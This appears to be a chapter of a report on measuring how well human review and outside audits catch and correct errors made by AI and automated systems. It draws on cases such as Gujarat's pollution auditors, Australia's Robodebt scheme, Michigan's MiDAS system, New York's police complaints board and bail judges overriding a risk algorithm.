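Sánchez reviews a trial with 50 doctors, and the first row gives its median scores for diagnostic reasoning. The doctors did no worse with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but they would have scored far higher by copying its answers. In the second row, the doctors scored higher than a useless AI but would have done better without it.

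The third row uses the other kind of help that Shi and colleagues tested, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts and usually filled in the answers for people to check. People and Gemini together narrowly passed both tests, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with this help. An operator that wants its reviewers to catch errors can't rely on either test, and needs to compare their accuracy when the AI's answer is shown with their accuracy when it is hidden.

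The first test is especially easy for the benefits office to pass because someone re-examines every proposal that caseworkers send back, so a false alarm takes time but rarely produces a wrong decision. Review reduces wrong decisions from about 1,700 to about 1,200 per 100,000, even though the office misses 70% of the AI's errors.

The second test is harder to pass and to run. If caseworkers deciding from scratch made 800 errors per 100,000 decisions, the office would fail, but it would need around 10,000 decisions made each way to detect the difference reliably. A failure wouldn't settle whether to keep the AI, because caseworkers would decide far fewer cases from scratch and claimants would wait longer for their money.

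### Loss of skill

The second test also assumes that people working alone will stay as good as they were. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they will get worse, because overseeing an AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice for taking over when it fails.

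They wrote a position paper, and there is still little direct evidence. Sánchez found only one study that measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had worked with AI. In that study, four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and nobody knows whether the decline lasted.

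Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how quickly skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The benefits office's eight hidden proposals a day would provide a little of that practice.

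Those cases would also show whether caseworkers were getting worse at deciding alone. If they were, the office would find the second test easier to pass each year without any improvement in its decisions. It should therefore measure their unaided accuracy before it introduces the AI, or as soon as possible afterwards, and compare later results with that figure.

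## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The benefits office's estimate that caseworkers catch 30% of errors depends on one examiner, who re-read 1,000 approved files and found 12 wrong decisions. Suppose three of the 12 were close calls. Suppose also that the office's director hired her, will decide whether to renew her contract, and has to report the result to the ministry. She could honestly judge those three decisions correct without anyone asking her to, and that would lower the estimate of missed errors from 1,176 to 882 and raise the estimated catch rate to 36%.

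### The parts of institutional independence

A reviewer is institutionally independent if the organisation under review can't reward or punish her for what she finds, or hide it. An arrangement can meet some of these conditions and not others, so it helps to ask about each separately:

- Selection: an operator that picks its own reviewer can look for a lenient one, and reviewers who want the work have a reason to become known for leniency.
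- Payment: a reviewer who lives on the operator's fees may lose income by reporting bad news, even if the fee for the current report is fixed.
- Dismissal: an operator that can end the contract, or withdraw access, can do so after the first unwelcome finding.
- First sight of the report: an operator that reads the draft before anyone else can press for changes that nobody outside will know about.
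- Publication: if the operator decides what becomes public, an honest report may have no readers.

If the ministry paid the examiner but the director chose her, she would still have a reason to please the director. Even if the ministry drew her name at random, the director could ignore her report.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a four-level scale for audits of AI agents. The lowest level is self-review. The second is review by another team under the same management, and the third is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. At the top level, someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. They place most outside audits of algorithms today at the third level.

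### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much it matters who appoints and pays a reviewer comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules were strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. So some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

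Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit with a small profit.
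- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting them. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the engineers found in both groups.

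| Readings for all pollutants | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Violations reported, as a share of violations found by the engineers | 35% | 86% |

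The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is derived from the top two and gives an upper limit on the auditors' catch rate. The true rate could be lower, because some of the violations they reported may not have been real. Pollution also varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer won't always agree.

What auditors missed under the old arrangement had little to do with skill. Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the pool paid it than when the plant did.

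About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at the others. For organic pollution in waste water, a drop of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water rather than air, and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

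### Which of the changes worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, but they have some clues. The pollution levels that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules soon after the engineers had rechecked their work at one of those plants. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else may explain the differences.

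The parts are also likely to work poorly alone. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of testing, they will still skip the tests. Without backchecks, a plant can still bribe a better-paid auditor. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform couldn't expect an 80% improvement.

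More frequent inspections did not clearly have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to the organisation that funded the research, gives early results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Pollution fell by around 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

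AI auditors may be less dishonest than Gujarat's were, so a similar reform might improve their reports less. But false reports were relatively easy to expose in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. An auditor of a hiring tool can choose whichever defensible way of grouping applicants makes the client look best, without reporting any false numbers.

### Too many results just under the limit

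An analyst could have spotted a warning sign in the Gujarat reports without visiting a plant. The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of that limit. Statisticians call this clustering near a threshold "bunching".

Bunching just under the legal limit is suspicious because the limit doesn't correspond to any physical property of a chimney. Honest measurements should show roughly as many plants slightly above it as slightly below. An auditor who wants to report compliance without attracting attention will choose a number slightly under the limit, and so will an auditor who hasn't taken a measurement and needs a believable figure.

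There are innocent explanations too. Plants may spend just enough on filters to meet the limit, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, independent measurements would bunch in the same place. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit, compared with 7% according to the auditors. The amount of bunching that only the auditors' reports contain is

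**excess = share of reports just under the limit − share of independent measurements there**

which is 73 − 19 = 54 percentage points under the old rules. With assigned auditors it was 39 − 14 = 25 points, so even the reformed system had not put an end to shaded reports.

The same test could work for audits of hiring tools. American employment guidelines from 1978 also use the 80% threshold to compare groups' selection rates. Suppose 44 audits in a collection of published bias audits give a ratio between 0.80 and 0.85, and only eight give one between 0.75 and 0.80. If results were equally likely to fall in either range, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

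Bunching just above the threshold still wouldn't prove that the auditors had skewed their results. Vendors may have adjusted their tools until they passed, which is partly the purpose of an audit, or employers with a ratio of 0.78 may have stopped using the tool and published nothing. To find out, someone would have to recalculate a random sample of the ratios from the original data. An absence of bunching is also weak evidence of honesty, because auditors can invent results well above the threshold, and those who know about the test can vary their false numbers to avoid it.

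### Inspectors in global supply chains

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared different audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories wouldn't distort the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

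| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (about 0.3) |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more of the company's courses | About 0.14 more |
| The team included men and women, rather than only men | 7% more (nearly 0.5) |

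Payment does have an effect, but it is far smaller than the difference in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid could seldom choose a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including how dishonest the auditors were to begin with.

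Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no second measurement of the same factories, so they can't tell which audits were right. They interpret fewer reported violations as a sign of laxer auditing, but the audits that reported more may have included some false alarms. The brands also didn't decide at random who would pay, though the people the researchers interviewed said the decision didn't depend on a supplier's record.

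The result for returning auditors mildly supports rotation. An auditor who knows the site should find her way around faster, but she may look again at the problems she found last time, or may have grown friendly with the managers. The benefits office could pair its experienced examiner with a newcomer each year instead of replacing her.

Auditors' training mattered about as much as who paid them. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation per audit, a larger difference than that between supplier-paid and brand-paid audits. Even an independent auditor will miss most violations without knowing what to look for.

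### Who chooses the auditors of AI

The main arrangements for outside audits of AI resemble Gujarat's old rules more than the reformed ones. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an auditor of a hiring tool can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor. The city's own checks do little to make up for this, since the state Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems among companies where the city had found only one.

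The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover, among other things, the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, bars auditors who sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. These rules remove some of the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the platform still picks the auditor.

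Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly work with outside evaluators under private agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contracts are nearly always confidential and that developers sometimes don't disclose who the evaluators are. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

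| | Hiring tools in New York | Large platforms in the EU | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Employer or vendor | Platform | Developer and evaluator agree |
| Who pays? | Employer or vendor | Platform | Developer, donors or a government |
| Who can end the relationship? | Employer or vendor | Platform | Developer, by refusing access |
| Who sees the report first? | Employer or vendor | Platform | Depends on the contract |
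| Who publishes it? | Employer, which must post a summary | Platform, within three months and without confidential parts | Depends on the contract |

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to the next model. Charities and government institutes have this problem too when developers take part voluntarily. Replacing the developer's fee with a grant would solve only part of the problem. Evaluators also need a right to examine each new model regardless of what they reported about the last one.

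### Pools, licences and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits of AI developers. Regulators could run a common fund, the industry could pay a levy, or insurers or large business customers could hire the auditors. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk, although it may take little interest in harms that its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these arrangements, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

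Another approach is to license auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require an annual independent audit of large AI developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, reports that the government would license verification organisations under conflict-of-interest rules. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was last referred to two House committees.

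Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it did not stop false reports in Gujarat, where licensed auditors kept filing them until someone started checking their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to check AI auditors' work, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

The most practical objection to these reforms is that few people are qualified to be reviewers. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time evaluating the safety of advanced AI for outside organisations. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. With so few people, choosing reviewers at random might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity.

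Regulators can deal with much of this by choosing at random among qualified auditors, as the Gujarat researchers did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, but that experts who own shares could work on narrow technical questions if they disclose their holdings. Several of their co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. This conflict of interest is a reason to look for other estimates of how much auditing is needed, but the shortage of experts is still real.

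Outsiders also know the system less well than the people who built it. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled its data. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that even experts find it hard to design tests that measure what they are supposed to. This is a good reason to let developers' staff explain the system and correct mistakes, but it hardly justifies letting the developer choose the reviewer, because an assigned auditor can ask the same staff the same questions.

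### Auditors that run on the same AI

AI agents could do some of the auditing and make a small number of experts go further. But an AI auditor can depend on the developer in a way that has nothing to do with money. If it runs on the same model as the system it examines, it will tend to overlook the same errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander show how quickly this reduces the value of extra auditors. If *n* auditors are equally good and the correlation between any two auditors' misses is ρ, they are worth only

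***n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]**

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, five auditors are worth 1.7, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. In one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes. If the benefits office wants an AI to re-read approved files, it should at least choose one from a different family than the AI that wrote the proposals, and test it on known errors.

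### Measuring a reviewer's independence

A contract can describe a reviewer as independent even when the operator still has several ways to influence her. Four measurements can help an outsider judge how much influence the operator has.

The simplest measure of a reviewer's financial independence is the share of its income that comes from the operator, including fees for consulting and other services. Accounting rules often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the level at which a client threatens its independence. An auditor with equal fees from every client needs at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at 10% or less. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that audits only the leading AI developers may not have enough potential clients. A low share doesn't prove independence if the auditor needs the operator's permission to work, so reports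 should also state who controls access.

A more direct test compares the same auditor's findings under different payers, as in Gujarat. Suppose an audit firm finds 12 errors per 1,000 approved decisions when the ministry pays and eight when the benefits office pays. With errors this rare, the firm would have to read nearly 10,000 files under each payer to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The test can be much smaller if it uses planted errors. If the firm catches 80% of them when the ministry pays and 60% when the office pays, about 80 planted errors under each payer would be enough, provided both sets are equally hard to catch.

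Measuring whether operators dismiss auditors for adverse reports requires records from many operators. Suppose 40 benefits offices each hire an auditor, and ten receive an adverse report. The following year, four of those ten (40%) change auditors, compared with three of the other 30 (10%). A gap at least that large in this direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. Some offices may have changed auditors because of a rotation rule or a cheaper offer, so the ministry should ask for the reason. It should also count the adverse reports, because if there are none, the absence of dismissals may mean that auditors avoid writing them for fear of being dismissed.

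Edits before publication are harder to interpret because many improve the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a chance to correct factual errors, with their responses on record. Suppose an auditor's draft on the benefits office contains 20 findings and the final version contains 15. If the office produced documents that disproved three of the missing findings, the auditor was right to remove them. The count should include the other two, which were removed without new evidence, and any findings the auditor softened. Removals for confidentiality should be counted separately, and someone other than the operator should check whether they changed the conclusions. These checks are impossible if the operator holds the only copy of the draft, so the auditor should send it to the ministry and the office at the same time.

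## Whether a caught error is corrected

Last year the benefits office's caseworkers caught 500 of the AI's errors, and the office corrected 400 of them before payment. In the other 100 cases, the claimant still got the wrong amount. So *a*, the share of caught errors that someone corrects in time, is 400 / 500 = 0.8. The catch rate therefore overstates how many claimants the reviews protected.

A reviewer who finds an error must be able to get the decision changed before it causes harm. Even then, the AI will repeat the mistake with later claimants unless someone fixes the underlying fault. The four-step formula counts each error separately, so it doesn't show whether anyone fixed that fault.

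### Robodebt and the appeals tribunal

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits, she would truthfully report no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits.

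The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many of its members noticed the fault. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because it was based on averaging. (A minister's statement to Parliament, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives 424.) Tribunal members accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but the Commission found that they hadn't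 considered the relevant law.

In March 2017 one tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. The department didn't appeal the ruling; an appeal would have brought the issue into the open. In the Commission's view, the department carried out such rulings only as far as was convenient and kept averaging everyone else's income.

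The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is roughly 900 people for every tribunal decision against averaging. One well-reasoned ruling was enough to show that the formula was wrong, so it hardly mattered here that appeals are a biased sample of errors.

Several things kept the rulings from having a wider effect. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients and tribunal members often didn't know about them. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she hadn't read Carney's ruling, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. However, she had sent the department's chief lawyer a list of cases that included this one. In 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints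 about government, dropped a section on the scheme's legality from a draft report after the department's head objected.

Correcting one case quickly can help keep the underlying fault in place. When a recipient called Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within five days. The Commission concluded that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on the averaging method itself. The scheme ended later that year, after a second recipient sued.

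The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell senior officials about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish its important decisions. The benefits office needs something similar on a smaller scale. Whenever a caseworker corrects an error, someone should be responsible for checking whether the same cause has affected other claimants.

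### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to flag claimants for fraud. It ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology. The state later reviewed a large number of the automatic findings and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also reviewed findings in which staff had taken some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had re-examined 14,454 of about 28,000 such cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

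The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but that is weak evidence about how much they helped. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the computer may have decided the ones with the weakest evidence by itself. The 47.5% is an interim figure for about half of the cases. Both percentages describe accusations that the agency made, so they leave out any that staff stopped. The comparison is still strong evidence that staff involvement wasn't enough, since thousands of wrong accusations got through.

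In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, a shortcut much like Robodebt's. Someone who checked the arithmetic could have found it correct and approved the accusation. Requiring a person to make every decision, as Michigan did from August 2015, doesn't remove a fault like this if the person uses the same method.

Michigan did go back to earlier cases. According to a later settlement notice from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, staff were reviewing about 50,000 fraud findings, affecting about 40,000 people, from the whole period of automatic decisions. For the first people accused, though, the reviews came more than two years late. The agency started work on replacing the system only in 2022, according to its director's letter to the state's auditors (Dale, 2023).

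### Recommended and imposed discipline in New York

New York's police complaints board, the CCRB, can find that an officer committed misconduct, but only the police commissioner can impose discipline. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations* followed 1,929 cases from January 2024 to May 2025. These were the less serious cases, in which the board recommended training or the loss of up to ten days' leave or pay.

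| What the police did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed the recommended discipline or more | 889 | 46.1% |
| Closed the case without reviewing it, as too late | 993 | 51.5% |
| Reviewed it and imposed nothing | 33 | 1.7% |
| Reviewed it and imposed something milder | 14 | 0.7% |

Among the 936 cases that the police did review, they followed the recommendation 95% of the time, so the problem was mostly late review rather than disagreement. The police asked the auditors to leave the unreviewed cases out of the calculation, but the auditors refused because that would have overstated how often the police agreed. An evaluator should report both the 46%, which measures how often a finding had its intended result, and the 95%, which helps explain why it so often didn't.

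The police and the board both contributed to the delay. State law gives the police 18 months from the incident to begin discipline, and for about two years they generally refused to consider cases that arrived with fewer than 60 days left. But finished investigations waited an average of 5.1 months for a panel of board members to vote on them, partly because the board had vacancies. The board completed upheld cases in an average of 476 days, which met its target of a 480-day average, but 62% of them took longer than 480 days.

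Commissioner Jessica Tisch dropped the 60-day rule in March 2025. According to the Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Annual Report 2025*, the police followed or exceeded 30% of all the board's disciplinary recommendations in 2024 and 84% in 2025. The board's investigators can hardly have improved that much in a year, so most of the increase must come from the change in police policy.

Discipline doesn't undo an unjustified search, and the board's recommendations may sometimes be wrong. These figures therefore measure whether findings have consequences, not whether anyone prevented harm.

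### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

So far the reviewers have mostly been right but lacked the power to act. Reviewers who have that power can replace a good decision with a bad one.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, both of which the researchers call misconduct, and recommends release or detention. Judges often override it, both to release defendants it recommends detaining and to detain defendants it recommends releasing.

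Comparing judges only by how much misconduct their released defendants commit would be unfair, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see very little of it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

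The difficulty is that judges detained some of those low-score defendants, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using the fact that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly all of the low-score group and others release fewer. Invented numbers show how this helps:

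| Share of the low-score group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 80% (stricter judges) | 14% |
| 90% (more lenient judges) | 15% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 16% |

Extending the trend to 100% gives an estimate for the whole group, including the people judges detained. If 18% of the defendants our judge released committed misconduct, compared with 16% for the algorithm at the same release rate, her overrides raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points.

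The extrapolation is the weakest step, but several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what the researchers assumed about detained defendants.

With it, they found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

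The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

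The law in this city doesn't allow judges any aim besides preventing misconduct, which is one answer to the objection that they may have others. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, which judges might care about most. The study tested judges' predictions, not their ability to notice a malfunction. A judge who predicts poorly might still notice that the algorithm had used someone else's criminal record.

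### Scoring overrides

The benefits office can see why it needs to know how many overrides are correct. If it automatically reversed all 2,000 proposals that caseworkers send back in a year, then

**net effect = errors corrected − errors introduced = 500 − 1,500 = −1,000**

and review would leave claimants with about 1,000 more wrong decisions than the AI would have made by itself. The office avoids this because a second person re-examines each case before anything changes.

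Overrides are easier to score for the office than for a court, because the file usually shows the right decision whether or not the office paid. An examiner should judge each override without knowing which answer came from the AI. Suppose 20 caseworkers each make 100 overrides a year. If 25 of one caseworker's overrides are right, her true rate probably lies between about 18% and 34%. That range is narrow enough to identify caseworkers who are much better or worse than the rest, but not to rank those in the middle.

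When only some outcomes can be observed, as in lending or decisions about whom to investigate for fraud, an operator can use the bail researchers' method if it assigns cases to reviewers at random.

### Measuring correction

The simplest measure is the share of caught errors corrected before harm, which is 80% in the benefits office. The office should sort the other 100 caught errors by cause, because a backlog and a supervisor who refuses corrections need different remedies. The 80% will be too high if caseworkers notice errors but don't flag them, as Polish employment advisers may have done when their managers discouraged overrides.

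The office should measure time to correction from the AI's proposal until the claimant has the right amount of money. It should also record the date the error was flagged, to separate slow detection from slow repair. The New York board's experience shows why the office should report the share of errors corrected by the payment date as well as the average time to correction. A few very quick corrections can bring down the average while most claimants wait too long.

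To measure the share of similar past cases reopened, the office has to work out which earlier decisions the same fault could have affected. Suppose a caseworker discovers that the AI ignores letters in a certain file format, and a search finds 600 past decisions with such a letter on file. If the office reopens only the 150 whose claimants complained, the share is 25%. Many of the 600 decisions may be correct, but the office can't know which until it reviews them. Michigan eventually set out to review nearly all of its automatic fraud findings, whereas Robodebt's managers treated each tribunal ruling as if it applied to only one person.

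Recurrence is how often the same type of error appears after the repair, compared with before. To measure it, the office should check a random sample of new cases in which the error could occur. Caseworkers' flags are unreliable here because caseworkers may have stopped looking for a problem they believe is fixed, or given up reporting one that nobody fixes. If the AI used to ignore 20 letters in every 1,000 and an examiner finds no ignored letters in a sample of 300 new ones, the true rate could still be as high as 10 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

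### Stop drills

The last measure is whether a reviewer can stop the whole system. A stop button that nobody has pressed is weak evidence of this, but the office can test it with an unannounced drill. An evaluator gives a caseworker realistic evidence that the AI has started misreading every payslip from a large employer, and asks her to get it stopped.

The evaluator then records whether the system stopped, how long that took, and how many proposals it made in the meantime. If the only manager with authority to stop it is on leave and the caseworker needs two days to find a deputy, the AI makes about 800 more proposals. If a faulty update made one in five of those wrong, caseworkers who catch 30% of errors would miss about 112 of the 160 wrong proposals.

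A drill that halted real payments could leave people without rent money, so the office should run it on a copy of the system or with a spare day left before payments go out. Either way, the caseworker has to make the actual phone calls, and the manager has to decide without knowing that it's a drill. The drill should also test whether staff can keep urgent payments going by hand. If they can't, managers will be reluctant to stop the AI even when they believe the caseworker.

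### The case for limiting reviewers' power

There are good reasons to limit what reviewers can change. Two families with identical incomes should get the same benefit, but they may not if one caseworker is more generous than another. Overrides take time, which delays other people's payments. Reviewers can also act on prejudice, and the weight that the less accurate bail judges gave to race suggests this risk is real. Most judges in that study would have made better decisions by following the algorithm.

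Written reasons and later scoring can deal with much of this. The examiner can check the reasons, and the scores can show whether a caseworker is usually wrong or treats one group more harshly. The office could then train her, or require a colleague's agreement before her overrides take effect, while caseworkers who override well keep the power to do so. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest learning from the most skilled judges and looking for ways to constrain the least skilled.

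Both safeguards can fail. New York's police commissioner must explain in writing any departure from the complaints board's recommendation, but the Comptroller's auditors found that the police didn't consistently report what discipline they had imposed. Requiring long written reasons also discourages justified overrides, so a sentence citing the relevant document should be enough.

Scrutiny that ignores whether decisions are correct may not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

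The limits can also depend on how easily someone can undo the reviewer's action. Any caseworker should be able to hold a proposed benefit cut for a day while a colleague checks it, because a mistaken hold does little damage. Holding a payment may leave a family without food, in which case the office should pay first and recover the money later if the caseworker was right.

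## A measurement programme for one deployed system

The benefits office now has an estimate for each of the four steps. Caseworkers see every proposal, so *s* is 1. A careful expert could find 60% of the errors from the screen, caseworkers notice about half of those, and the office corrects 80% of the errors they catch in time. Therefore

**prevention rate = 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24**

The AI makes roughly 1,700 wrong proposals a year. Review stops about 400 of them, and about 1,300 claimants still get the wrong amount. Uncertainty in the re-review alone means the prevention rate could be from about 16% to 34%.

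The office could have calculated the 24% without the breakdown, by dividing the errors it corrected by the total number of errors. The breakdown is useful for comparing repairs.

| | *v* | *d* | *a* | Prevention rate | Wrong decisions left per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | about 1,300 |
| Office corrects every caught error | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 30% | about 1,200 |
| AI's proposal no longer sways caseworkers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 34% | about 1,100 |
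| Screen shows the evidence for 90% of errors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% | about 1,100 |
| All three repairs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 63% | about 600 |
| No repairs, but the AI makes half as many errors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | about 600 |

A better screen would help more than perfect follow-up, as long as caseworkers still notice half of the visible errors when they have more to read. But perfect follow-up might be much cheaper, since it involves only 100 cases a year.

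The last row is the most important. Halving the AI's errors would help claimants about as much as all three repairs to the review, even though the prevention rate wouldn't change. The EDPS warns that relying on people to catch errors can lead organisations to put off testing and improving the system. An office that tracked only its prevention rate could put off that work for the same reason.

### Why the two catch rates differ

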